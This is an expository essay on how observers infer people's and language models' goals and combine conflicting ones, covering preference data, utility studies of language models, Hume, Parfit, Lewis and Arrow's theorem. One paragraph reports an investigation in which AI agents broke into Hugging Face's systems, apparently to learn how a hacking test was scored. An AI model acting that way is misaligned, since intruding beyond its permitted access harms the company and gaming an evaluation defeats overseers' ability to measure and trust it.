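Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets. Of those political tweets, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological selection. Users also said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the selected tweets were less angry and hostile, but the selection may also have favoured views that users already held.

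This evidence reduces one ambiguity, because an observer who saw only the engagement might have concluded that users wanted more of these tweets. It does not show which of the two sources to believe. The comparison is also indirect, because the researchers used the algorithm's predictions of engagement instead of matching each user's clicks with that user's answers.

### Response times

How often someone chooses an option can mislead us about how much they like it. Suppose Ben's tastes vary from day to day, and he chooses coffee over tea on 60 mornings out of 100. On those mornings he might prefer coffee by 1 unit of utility, and on the other 40 he might prefer tea by 3. On average he would prefer tea, since 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 3 = −0.6. The standard model of random errors rules out this possibility only by assuming a particular pattern of variation.

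In *Time Will Tell*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021) showed that response times can replace that assumption. They assume that people decide faster when one option is much better than the other at that moment. An observer can then count how many times Ben chose each drink within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If he chose coffee at least as often as tea within every time limit, he does not prefer tea on average, whatever the pattern of variation.

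To see why, let v be the amount by which Ben prefers coffee on a given morning, with a negative v meaning that he prefers tea. He decides within a given time limit only if v is above some number k or below −k. If coffee is at least level at every limit, then P(v > k) is at least as large as P(v < −k) for every positive k. The average of v is

E[v] = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > k) − P(v < −k)] dk

and this cannot be negative if the term in brackets never is. In the example, Ben would choose tea quickly and coffee slowly. Tea would be ahead at short time limits, so the observer could not conclude from the 60 coffees that he prefers coffee.

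Response times help show how strong a preference is, but only if the person is comparing the options. If Ben reaches for coffee out of habit, he will be quick whether or not he likes it much. Response times also don't help rule out a planner that does the opposite of what Ben wants, since such a planner could be just as quick when Ben strongly prefers one option.

### Attention

People can ignore an option because they don't want it or because they haven't noticed it. Suppose a reader opens 30% of the long articles in his feed. He may notice all of them and want to read 30%, or notice half of them and want to read 60% of those. A record of where he looked could distinguish these cases if he considered every article he looked at. The record would be less useful if he had learned to look away from long articles because he never enjoys them.

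Attention can also take effort, and an observer can try to infer how much from people's choices. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) that assumes people decide how closely to examine their situation by weighing the benefit against the effort. The observer then looks for a reward function and a measure of effort that together explain the choices.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) showed why the cost of information matters by studying an agent who can acquire information before making a single choice. Rawat and Rust explain that, with a standard measure of information, the agent's choices follow the same kind of formula as Nora's and Omar's. If two options look equally good beforehand, the probability of choosing the better one depends on the difference in their value divided by the unit cost of information. Choosing it 73% of the time therefore fits a difference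 of 1 and a cost of 1, or a difference of 10 and a cost of 10. Someone who often chooses the worse option may care little about the difference, or may care a great deal but find it hard to tell which option is better.

### The agent's internal workings

Examining an agent's internal workings can rule out some planners that would produce the same behaviour. Suppose an engineer inspects a program that orders drinks and finds that it scores coffee 5 and tea 2, then orders the drink with the higher score. When she swaps the scores, it orders tea, so she can conclude that the program does not order coffee every time.

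The reversed planner remains possible, so the engineer can conclude that the score measures what the program wants only by assuming that a program wants whatever its choices tend to increase. This assumption is natural, but nothing in the code establishes it.

Some AI systems also write out their reasoning before they act, which can help distinguish motives if the text reflects what leads to the act. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI-testing organisation METR, used agents' recorded reasoning and messages, as well as their acts, to judge why they had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how a test of their hacking skills was scored, rather than to steal the answers, partly because many of them were already confident that their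 tasks were impossible.

### Utilities from language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined choices with evidence from inside the models. They studied 23 language models using a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, to allow for any bias towards the first or second option.

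They then fitted a utility function in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time.

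Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly selected sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the shopper's apple, pear and plum. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would have produced cycles in a quarter of the sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to calculate the utilities from the numbers inside each model as it processed a description of a single outcome, using weighted sums of those numbers called linear probes. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that such a model contains information that could rank an outcome before it is given the alternative. It does not show that the model uses the information to choose, since a probe could be detecting how favourably people usually write about the outcome. To find out, researchers would have to change these internal numbers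 and see whether the choices changed.

Some of the inferred values were alarming. GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. To obtain such figures, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility of a · ln N + b to saving N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is given by

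ln N = (b_Japan − b_US) / a

When a is small, the model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives, so even a slight preference produces a large exchange rate. Take a hypothetical model, not GPT-4o, with a = 0.1 and variances of 1. If it chose Japan only 56% of the time when the numbers were equal, it would appear to value one Japanese life as much as ten American lives. An exchange rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how strong a preference is.

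A model that must answer "A" or "B" also cannot indicate indifference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they gave a model that option. They also asked five models 180 opinion-survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. All five models' answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey.

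These format effects come from survey questions rather than choices between outcomes, so they do not directly refute the fitted utilities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same kind of fitting to seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had already found weaker agreement when models could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire. In these tests, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases.

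The fitted utilities therefore predict answers well for similar questions in a similar format. The evidence that they predict what a model will do in other settings is much weaker, and showing that satisfying them would be good for the model would require further assumptions.

Testing a model with different wordings could make the inference more secure, but the observer must decide which changes shouldn't matter. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses both paraphrases and changes of context. If a paraphrase changes the answer, that counts against a stable preference. A change of context is harder to interpret because, as with Sen's last apple, it may change what the choice means. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 15 kinds of choice task and estimates preferences and errors together. A preference that appears in many tasks is less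 likely to be a quirk of one format, but how the researchers separate preferences from errors still depends on how they model errors.

### A model report for the Twitter study

A report on what Twitter users want could first describe the data, in which 806 users rated tweets from two selections, one ranked by predicted engagement and the other by time. It should then state its assumptions that the engagement ranking reflects what these users actually engage with and that they rated the tweets honestly. It should also either assume that users have the same goals when they browse as when they answer a survey, or say how those goals differ.

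Under these assumptions, several goals are compatible with both the engagement and the ratings. If "honest" allows for some embarrassment about admitting to a taste for arguments, they include these three:

| What users want | Why they engage with hostile political tweets | Why they do not rate them highly | What they would probably do with an optional filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calmer feed | They find them hard to ignore | They would rather not see them | Turn it on and keep it on |
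| The excitement of an argument | They enjoy them | They are embarrassed to say so | Leave it off |
| To answer their opponents | They want to reply | They dislike what the tweets say | Leave it off while their opponents keep posting |

Different users may have different goals, and one user may have more than one. Offering the filter would be a useful next experiment, but someone would still have to argue that users' decisions about the filter are a better guide to their interests than their clicks are.

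Whichever of the three goals we assume, ranking by engagement will continue to favour hostile political tweets if conditions stay the same, and engagement with such a tweet is poor evidence that users will say they want to see it. The data do not show that users would be better off with a feed based on their stated wishes, because such a feed would suit someone who wants a calmer feed but not someone who enjoys the arguments.

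## Whether a goal can be correct or mistaken

Suppose an observer offers the filter, watches what people do with it, and concludes that one Twitter user wants the excitement of an argument. The observer may still think she is wrong to want it. More data about her behaviour will not settle whether she is wrong, because the data only help to establish what she wants.

### Hume on reason and desire

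In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason can never show a desire to be wrong in itself. His first argument is about motivation. Reason can work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or discover causes and effects, but neither moves anyone who doesn't already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Only an impulse can oppose a desire, so if reason produces no impulses, it cannot oppose desires. Hume concludes that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions".

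Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot be true or false because it represents nothing, whereas a belief represents something and can fail to match it. Being angry, he says, no more refers to an object than being tall does. This goes too far, because the gardener's wish is clearly a wish for rain. But Hume needs only the weaker claim that the wish does not represent rain as falling, so a dry day cannot contradict it.

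Hume writes that he would not be going against reason if he preferred the end of the world to a scratch on his finger, or a smaller good to one he admits is greater. He accepts that such preferences can be harmful, but thinks people condemn them out of feeling, not because they have found them to be false.

Later in the *Treatise*, Hume remarks that moralists start with statements about what is and move, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. Readers usually take the lesson to be that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do or want. "Arguing makes her anxious" does not entail that the Twitter user ought to lose her taste for it, unless we add the premise that she ought to avoid anxiety. An observer's records of clicks and moods contain no such premise. Nobody can therefore deduce what people ought to want from those records alone,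 though there may still be truths about it.

### Means and ends

Hume allows that a desire can be called mistaken in only two cases: when it rests on a false belief about what exists, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. For example, someone may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but stop longing for it once he is convinced that it isn't. Hume insists that even in these cases the mistake lies in the judgement and not in the desire.

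Philosophers now express this by separating instrumental goals, which a person has because they lead to something else, from final goals, which she has for their own sake. An observer can check an instrumental goal by checking the belief behind it. If the Twitter user argues to change her opponents' minds, researchers could survey the opponents. If none of them ever changes their mind, her goal of arguing is mistaken because it rests on a false belief, which is the only way Hume would allow a goal to be mistaken.

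To make this check, an observer must know which goals are final, and behaviour often doesn't show that, as with Nora's and Omar's climbs. The user may not know either. If she keeps arguing after reading the survey, she may enjoy arguing for its own sake, distrust the survey, or be acting out of habit. On Hume's view, events can therefore correct many everyday goals, and only final goals are exempt.

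### Facts about value

Moral realists think some final goals are mistaken too, because they hold that there are facts about what is good that don't depend on what anyone wants. On this view, a man who wants to torture animals for fun is wrong in much the same way as someone who believes the earth is flat. Realists needn't say this about every goal, and could accept both the gardener's wish for rain and his neighbour's wish for sun.

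Realism fits how people argue and change their minds. Someone who once defended slavery and now opposes it usually thinks he was wrong before, not just that his tastes have changed. Realists also have a good reply to the complaint that nobody can observe goodness. Nobody can observe that simplicity is a reason to believe a theory either, yet scientists rely on it. A critic who accepts only what observation can establish would have to give up standards for belief as well as for goals.

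Gilbert Harman made the best-known objection in 1977. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber thinks a proton has passed, and the proton helps explain what she sees. Someone who sees children setting fire to a cat thinks the act is wrong, but his upbringing seems enough to explain why he thinks so, whether or not there are moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people do explain events by moral facts, as when they say Hitler did what he did because he was depraved. Harman's defenders can answer that a description of Hitler's psychology without the word "depraved" would explain his acts just as well.

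How to check a goal depends on the kind of realism. Some realists identify goodness with something observable, such as human flourishing. An outside observer could then measure whether the user's arguments damage her health and friendships. But the observer would first have to defend the claim that goodness is the thing being measured, and no measurement can do that. Other realists think that facts about value are outside the natural world and that we discover them by reasoning. On this view, we check a goal by comparing it with our judgements about particular cases and with general principles, revising each until they agree. An outsider can do this as well as the agent can, but two careful people who start from different judgements may reach opposite conclusions. Neither approach has an equivalent of the weather record used in the Brier score, which both forecasters must accept.

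### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described a man who cares about pain as other people do, except that he never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one to suffer it, and he has no odd beliefs about the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

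Hume's two exceptions do not cover this man, because his preference does not rest on a false belief and he is not choosing bad means to an end. Yet almost everyone who hears the story thinks he is making a mistake. Parfit argues that he is, because the day of the week gives him no reason to care less about agony.

An observer can detect part of the problem from the man's choices. On Monday he would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if it would then hurt more, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. A trader could profit from this every week. But the losses show only that his preferences on Monday conflict with those on Tuesday, not which of them is wrong. He could also avoid the losses by making Monday's decision binding, but he would then suffer the more painful operation.

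Parfit's own check is to ask what about Tuesdays could matter, and he finds nothing. Anyone can do this check, but they have to use their own judgement about what counts as a reason. Broome's rule for describing outcomes relies on the same kind of judgement.

Sharon Street, a critic of realism, argued in 2009 that the intuition is less secure than it looks, because we have trouble imagining a man who dreads all pain except pain on Tuesdays and whose other attitudes fit this. If we fill in the details until he is coherent, she thinks, he seems less like someone who has missed a fact and more like a very strange creature with different concerns. Her reply is reasonable, though many people will still find it hard to believe that he has no reason to avoid agony on a Tuesday. Even if Parfit is right, the case shows only that it is a mistake to make an arbitrary exception to a goal the man already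 has. It does not show which goals to start with.

### A fully informed adviser

Other philosophers look for a standard within the agent. On an ideal-adviser view, a goal is correct for someone if a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want her to have it. Peter Railton's 1986 example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

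Lonnie's wish for milk is instrumental, so Hume could agree that it fails. Ideal-adviser views go further because information can also change what people want for its own sake. Someone who has always wanted fame might lose interest after living with it for a year. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed calling a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant facts.

This check is partly empirical. An outside observer could begin by giving the person information and seeing which desires remain, much as doctors explain a treatment before asking for consent. But nobody can supply all the facts, and their order or vividness may affect the result. A person who pictured in detail what goes on in other diners' stomachs might never want to eat in company again, though that wouldn't show she was wrong to want it before. The observer therefore has to make another normative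 assumption, about which changes count as improvements.

What a person would want if fully informed also depends on her psychology. She can be wrong about it, because it is independent of what she wants now. But a man who wants his rival to suffer may still want that when he knows everything. Michael Smith hoped that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires, which would bring this view close to realism. This is hard to test because no one has observed a fully rational person.

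### Desire as belief about the good

If desires were simply beliefs about what is good, goals would be true or false. Lewis (1999) argues against a view of this kind in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988. His opponent describes a department that must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your friendly and fair-minded old friend, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, apparently against all your desires, because you believe that hiring him would be good.

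Lewis replies that you do want to hire the best candidate, but that this desire is "cold", without enthusiasm. Hume similarly said that people mistake calm desires for reason because they barely feel them. Someone observing the vote could not tell whether a belief or a cold desire produced it, so Lewis turns to decision theory.

He considered a rational agent whose desire for anything exactly matches her confidence that it is good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set out a simple version of his argument, which Lewis published in 1996. Let V(A) be the desirability of a proposition A in Jeffrey's theory, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that A is good. The view is then

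V(A) = P(Å)

Let V′ and P′ be the agent's desirabilities and probabilities after she learns that A is true. Lewis also assumes that learning this does not change how desirable A is, an assumption that Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance:

V′(A) = V(A)

The first equation must still hold after she learns that A is true, so V′(A) = P′(Å). By Bayes' rule, P′(Å) is P(Å|A), the probability that A is good given that A is true. Putting these together,

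P(Å) = V(A) = V′(A) = P(Å|A)

So A and Å must be independent, meaning that the truth of A is no evidence about whether A is good. They must also stay independent whatever else the agent learns, which is impossible except in trivial cases.

Suppose the gardener thinks there is a 1/2 probability that it will rain tomorrow and a 1/2 probability that rain would be good, and treats the two as independent. A reliable friend then tells him that at least one of the two is true.

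| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It rains, and rain is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It rains, and rain is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It stays dry, and rain would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It stays dry, and rain would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that rain is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that rain is good, given that it rains | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After the friend's message, the equation requires the desirability of rain to be 2/3. If the gardener then learned that it will rain, the equation would require 1/2, but under Invariance, learning this should not change the desirability of rain. He can therefore satisfy both the equation and Invariance only by refusing to update by Bayes' rule.

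Lewis's original 1988 proof uses a rule for updating on evidence that leaves the agent uncertain. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that as such evidence comes in, the probability of Å changes as a linear function, while the desirability of A changes as the ratio of two linear functions, so the two do not stay equal. Requiring only a rough match does not help, because the difference can be large.

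### The assumption that desirability stays fixed

Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the conclusion follows but reject Invariance, which they say contradicts the standard form of Jeffrey's theory. An earlier draft, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), gives the reasons in detail. Desirability measures how welcome the news of A would be. The proposition that it will either rain or stay dry is no news at all, so its desirability is constant, and by convention zero. It is also an average of the desirabilities of rain and dry weather:

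P(rain) · V(rain) + P(dry) · V(dry) = 0

As the gardener becomes surer of rain, the first term dominates, so the desirability of rain has to approach zero. If he prefers rain to dry weather by 2 units throughout, the figures are:

| Probability of rain | Desirability of rain | Desirability of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.98 |

The same thing happens if we measure desire by what someone would give up. The gardener might pay $10 to make it rain, but nothing once he knows it will rain anyway.

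Lewis assumed Invariance because he thought that a fully specified possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so we can value it by that hypothesis without consulting our own opinions. On this view, if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, that would be good, even though we are sure that pain is not in fact good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* objects that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone who believes in goodness can accept that rain would be good without accepting that there are propositions about their own goodness.

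In the table, the gardener's preference for rain never changes, and only the zero point moves. A defender of Lewis could instead fix the zero point and let the desirability of "rain or dry" vary. Invariance would then hold and the contradiction would return, which seems to limit this reply. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* mentions this option but treats it as a non-standard reading of Jeffrey. So Lewis's argument does not follow from decision theory alone, but the choice of scale it depends on is not absurd.

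Byrne and Hájek's *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997) offers two other replies to the refutation. One is to adopt a version of causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause rather than by what they are evidence for. The other is to say that the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents.

### More than two degrees of goodness

The simple equation also fails for a reason that doesn't depend on Invariance. In an example from *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Ann and Bob fall off a boat and are about to drown. Their friend is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about saving Bob. He also thinks that saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. If he is 95% sure that saving Ann is good, the equation would require a probability of 1.9 that saving both is good. To keep that probability from exceeding 1,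 he could be at most 50% sure that saving Ann is good. With six friends in the water, he could be at most about 17% sure about each.

The trouble is that the equation treats things as either good or not, with nothing in between. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires something to the degree that she expects it to be good. If G₁, G₂ and so on are the propositions that the world is good to degree 1, 2 and so on, then

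V(A) = 1 · P(G₁|A) + 2 · P(G₂|A) + …

If someone is 95% sure that saving one friend is good to degree 10 and saving both is good to degree 20, and thinks there is a 5% chance that neither has any value, then their desire to save one friend has degree 9.5 and their desire to save both has degree 19.

Learning that A is true does not change any probability conditional on A, so Broome's equation seems to imply Invariance. There is no conflict if the zero point stays fixed. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues that with Jeffrey's usual zero, the G propositions must change their content. Once the gardener is certain of rain, a rainy day moves from the class "good to degree 1" to the class "good to degree 0". Hájek and Pettit had already suggested a similar way to avoid the problem for the simple equation, by letting what counts as good depend partly on the agent's state of mind. Lewis thought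 this too easy, because nothing would then make Å the proposition that A is objectively good.

Broome's thesis leaves open whether goals can be mistaken. He thinks followers of Hume and their opponents should both accept it and disagree only about what makes a world good. If the agent's desires make it good, the thesis gives no independent standard for her goals. If something else does, she can desire exactly what she expects to be good and still be wrong. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* adds that a realist can treat the ranking of worlds as objective even though the numbers change with the agent's beliefs. To score the agent's expectations, an observer would still need to know how good the world turned out to be.

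### Refining values

People also revise their goals by thinking about them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model this with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first each sees only two options, sharing it or fighting over it, and considers them equally good. After reflection they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. They now see that one way of sharing the orange suits them both and another suits neither.

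London and Mohseni prove that an agent should expect to gain from such reflection if it is free. Suppose the baker values sharing at 5. She expects that when she thinks about two equally likely ways of sharing, one will seem worth 8 and the other 2, but she does not yet know which. Without reflection she gets the average of 5, and with it she can choose the version worth 8. In general, if the two versions have values u₁ and u₂, and p is the probability of the first, then

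max(u₁, u₂) ≥ p · u₁ + (1 − p) · u₂

and the left side is strictly greater unless u₁ = u₂ or p is 0 or 1. If reflection has a fixed cost and each round yields less than the last, she should continue for as long as the expected gain covers the cost.

The proof relies on the refinement reflection principle, under which the agent's present valuation of an act equals the average valuation she expects to have after reflection. A similar rule for beliefs is that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after seeing some evidence. The principle requires her to trust the process of reflection. Someone who expects a cult to give her new values during "reflection" has no reason to let those values guide her now.

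London and Mohseni measure the gain from refinement by the agent's own values, and describe refinement as specifying more precisely the commitments she already endorses, so refinement in their model is not correction in the realist's sense. A cruel man who thought carefully about which kinds of cruelty he enjoys could expect to gain in the same way. The baker learns that she wanted the orange for its rind, so her goal of getting the whole fruit was instrumental. If she had said she cared about the whole orange, she would have been mistaken about what she wanted, which is an error of attribution. On an ideal-adviser view, her reflection would also count as correction if it brought her closer to what she would want when fully informed, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

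### Which views keep the asymmetry

Hume's view fully preserves the asymmetry between beliefs and final goals. So does expressivism, which holds that calling a goal wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing a fact. Many expressivists still want to call the torturer's goal mistaken, and they can, but in doing so they are opposing the goal rather than reporting that it conflicts with the facts. John Mackie's error theory, from 1977, also implies that the facts cannot show any goal to be correct. Mackie thought that people who call a goal objectively good are trying to state a fact, and that all such statements are false.

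Ideal-adviser views weaken the asymmetry between beliefs and goals. On these views, a final goal is mistaken when it differs from what the agent would want if she knew more, and an observer can gather some evidence about that. But two fully informed people may want opposite things without either being mistaken, whereas two opposite forecasts of tomorrow's rain cannot both be right.

Realists hold that final goals, like beliefs, can be mistaken. Their view gives less reason to think that events can reveal the mistake. Only realists who identify goodness with something measurable can give the observer a test similar to checking a forecast, and the observer must accept that identification before using the test. For other realists, a dispute about whether the Twitter user ought to enjoy her arguments may have a right answer that nobody can find, like the dispute about ancient rain on the hill.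 Hume would say it has no right answer, like the difference between the gardener and his neighbour.

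## Combining the goals of agents who disagree

People who want different things often have to decide together, whether or not anyone can show that one of them is mistaken. Ben, the coffee drinker, now shares a pot with two colleagues, Ann and Dora, and they can fill it with only one drink each morning. Suppose an observer has worked out what all three want:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
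|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | tea | coffee | cocoa |
| Ben | coffee | cocoa | tea |
| Dora | cocoa | tea | coffee |

### Condorcet's cycle

An obvious method is to vote on two drinks at a time. Ann and Dora prefer tea to coffee, so tea beats coffee by two votes to one. Ann and Ben prefer coffee to cocoa, so coffee beats cocoa. But Ben and Dora prefer cocoa to tea, so cocoa beats tea. Whichever drink is chosen, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

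If the three vote on two drinks and then put the winner against the third drink, the order of the votes determines the result, so whoever sets the order can get their own favourite. Cocoa wins if the first vote is between tea and coffee, tea wins if it is between coffee and cocoa, and coffee wins if it is between cocoa and tea.

An observer who recorded only the group's votes would see the same pattern as in the shopper's choices between apples, pears and plums. No ranking fits the group's votes, although each member has a consistent ranking.

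Such cycles may be fairly rare. If all 216 combinations of three people's rankings of three options are equally likely, only 12 of them, or about 6%, produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more likely with more voters and more options under this assumption, but even small systematic departures from it can make them much less likely.

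### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. He considered rules that take one ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and produce a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
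- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties. It compares every two options, and whenever x ranks no lower than y, and y no lower than z, x also ranks no lower than z.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
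- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs satisfies every condition except social ordering, which it violates whenever the majority's preferences form a cycle.

One proof of the theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do. The weak Pareto condition implies that the group of all agents is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

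Take a decisive group and split it in two. Suppose the members of one part rank the drinks as Ann does, the members of the other part rank them as Ben does, and everybody outside the group ranks them as Dora does. Both parts prefer coffee to cocoa, so the collective ranking puts coffee above cocoa. There are then two possibilities:

- If the collective ranking puts tea above cocoa, Ann's part has got its way on these two drinks against everyone else.
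- If it does not, cocoa is at least as good as tea. Coffee is above cocoa, so it must also be above tea, and Ben's part has got its way on coffee and tea against everyone else.

A part that prevails against everyone else on one pair prevails on every pair. Suppose Ann's part has prevailed on tea over cocoa. Now suppose its members rank coffee first, tea second and cocoa third, while everyone else prefers both coffee and cocoa to tea. The combined ranking puts coffee above tea because everyone agrees on that, and tea above cocoa because Ann's part prevails on that pair. It must therefore put coffee above cocoa. We haven't specified how the others rank coffee against cocoa, so by independence Ann's part prevails on that pair whatever they prefer. Similar steps cover all the other pairs, so Ann's part is decisive.

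We can repeat the split until the decisive group has only one member, who is a dictator. A rule that meets the other four conditions therefore violates non-dictatorship.

A dictator in Arrow's sense may have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem gives the example of Zelig, a man who takes on the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, he is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator, although he only follows others. This does not weaken the theorem, because unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle cases in which the dictator disagrees with everyone else.

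### Ways around the theorem

Many critics of the theorem reject independence. The Borda count, which violates it, gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, who get from four points for first place down to one for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed which of A and B they prefer.

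Arrow defended independence partly by arguing that behaviour could ideally reveal people's preferences among the available options, but not among options that society cannot choose. Gerry Mackie objected in 2003 that this does not support the condition as Arrow stated it. Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 American presidential election, so people's preferences about him were as observable as any others, but independence would still forbid using them to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush.

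The Borda count also rewards dishonesty, because the voter who prefers A gains by falsely ranking B last. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If a rule always picks a single winner, accepts all possible rankings and can choose at least three different options, then either it has a dictator or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. An observer who infers people's goals to make a joint decision for them faces a similar difficulty. If Ann knows the observer is watching, she may refuse coffee even when there is no tea, to make her dislike of coffee look stronger than it is.

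Unrestricted domain is easier to give up when people's goals have something in common. Three bears, for example, share a pot of porridge. Papa Bear wants it as hot as possible, Mama Bear wants it as cold as possible, and Baby Bear likes it warm, with hot as his second choice. If the options are ordered by temperature, each bear has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins, which here is warm porridge. An observer could gather evidence for this kind of agreement from each bear's choices.

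### The missing common unit

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which are roughly what an observer can infer from watching people choose between drinks. They ignore how much more Ben likes coffee than Ann likes tea. Arrow thought such a comparison was meaningless, so he saw no use for information about the strength of preferences.

Suppose Dora is on holiday, and Ann gains 1 unit of utility if the pot contains tea instead of coffee, while Ben gains 3 if it contains coffee instead of tea. Adding the gains favours coffee. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so we can multiply all of Ann's utilities by 5:

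| | Ann's gain from tea | Ben's gain from coffee | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scales | 1 | 3 | coffee |
| Ann's scale multiplied by 5 | 5 | 3 | tea |

Ann and Ben would each make the same choices whichever scale is used, even between gambles, so their behaviour cannot show which total to use. Ann's choices between gambles can show whether she prefers tea to coffee more strongly than she prefers coffee to cocoa, but not whether her preference for tea is stronger than Ben's for coffee.

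Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if a rule may use the sizes of each person's utilities but may not compare them between people. Independence requires the rule to rank two options using only each person's utilities for those two. If Ann has utilities of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, a change of scale can turn them into 100 and 99, or any other two numbers in the same order. So, for any two options, each person's utilities contain no more usable information than a ranking would.

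Sen also showed that comparisons between people open a way out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice lists several kinds of comparison, each of which makes some rule possible that meets all of Arrow's conditions:

| What we can compare | Example | A rule this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of welfare | Ann with coffee is worse off than Ben with tea | Choose the option under which the worst-off person is best off |
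| Gains and losses | Ben gains three times as much from coffee as Ann gains from tea | Choose the option with the highest total |
| Each person's welfare and a fixed threshold | Ann is below the poverty line and Ben is above it | Choose the option that leaves the fewest people below the line, with a fixed way of breaking ties |

Money doesn't give an observer a common unit for comparing how much Ann and Ben care about their drinks. If Ben would pay $3 for coffee and Ann would pay only $1 for tea, Ben may care more, or Ann may be poorer, so that each dollar matters more to her. Converting dollars into welfare would require the comparison the observer is trying to make.

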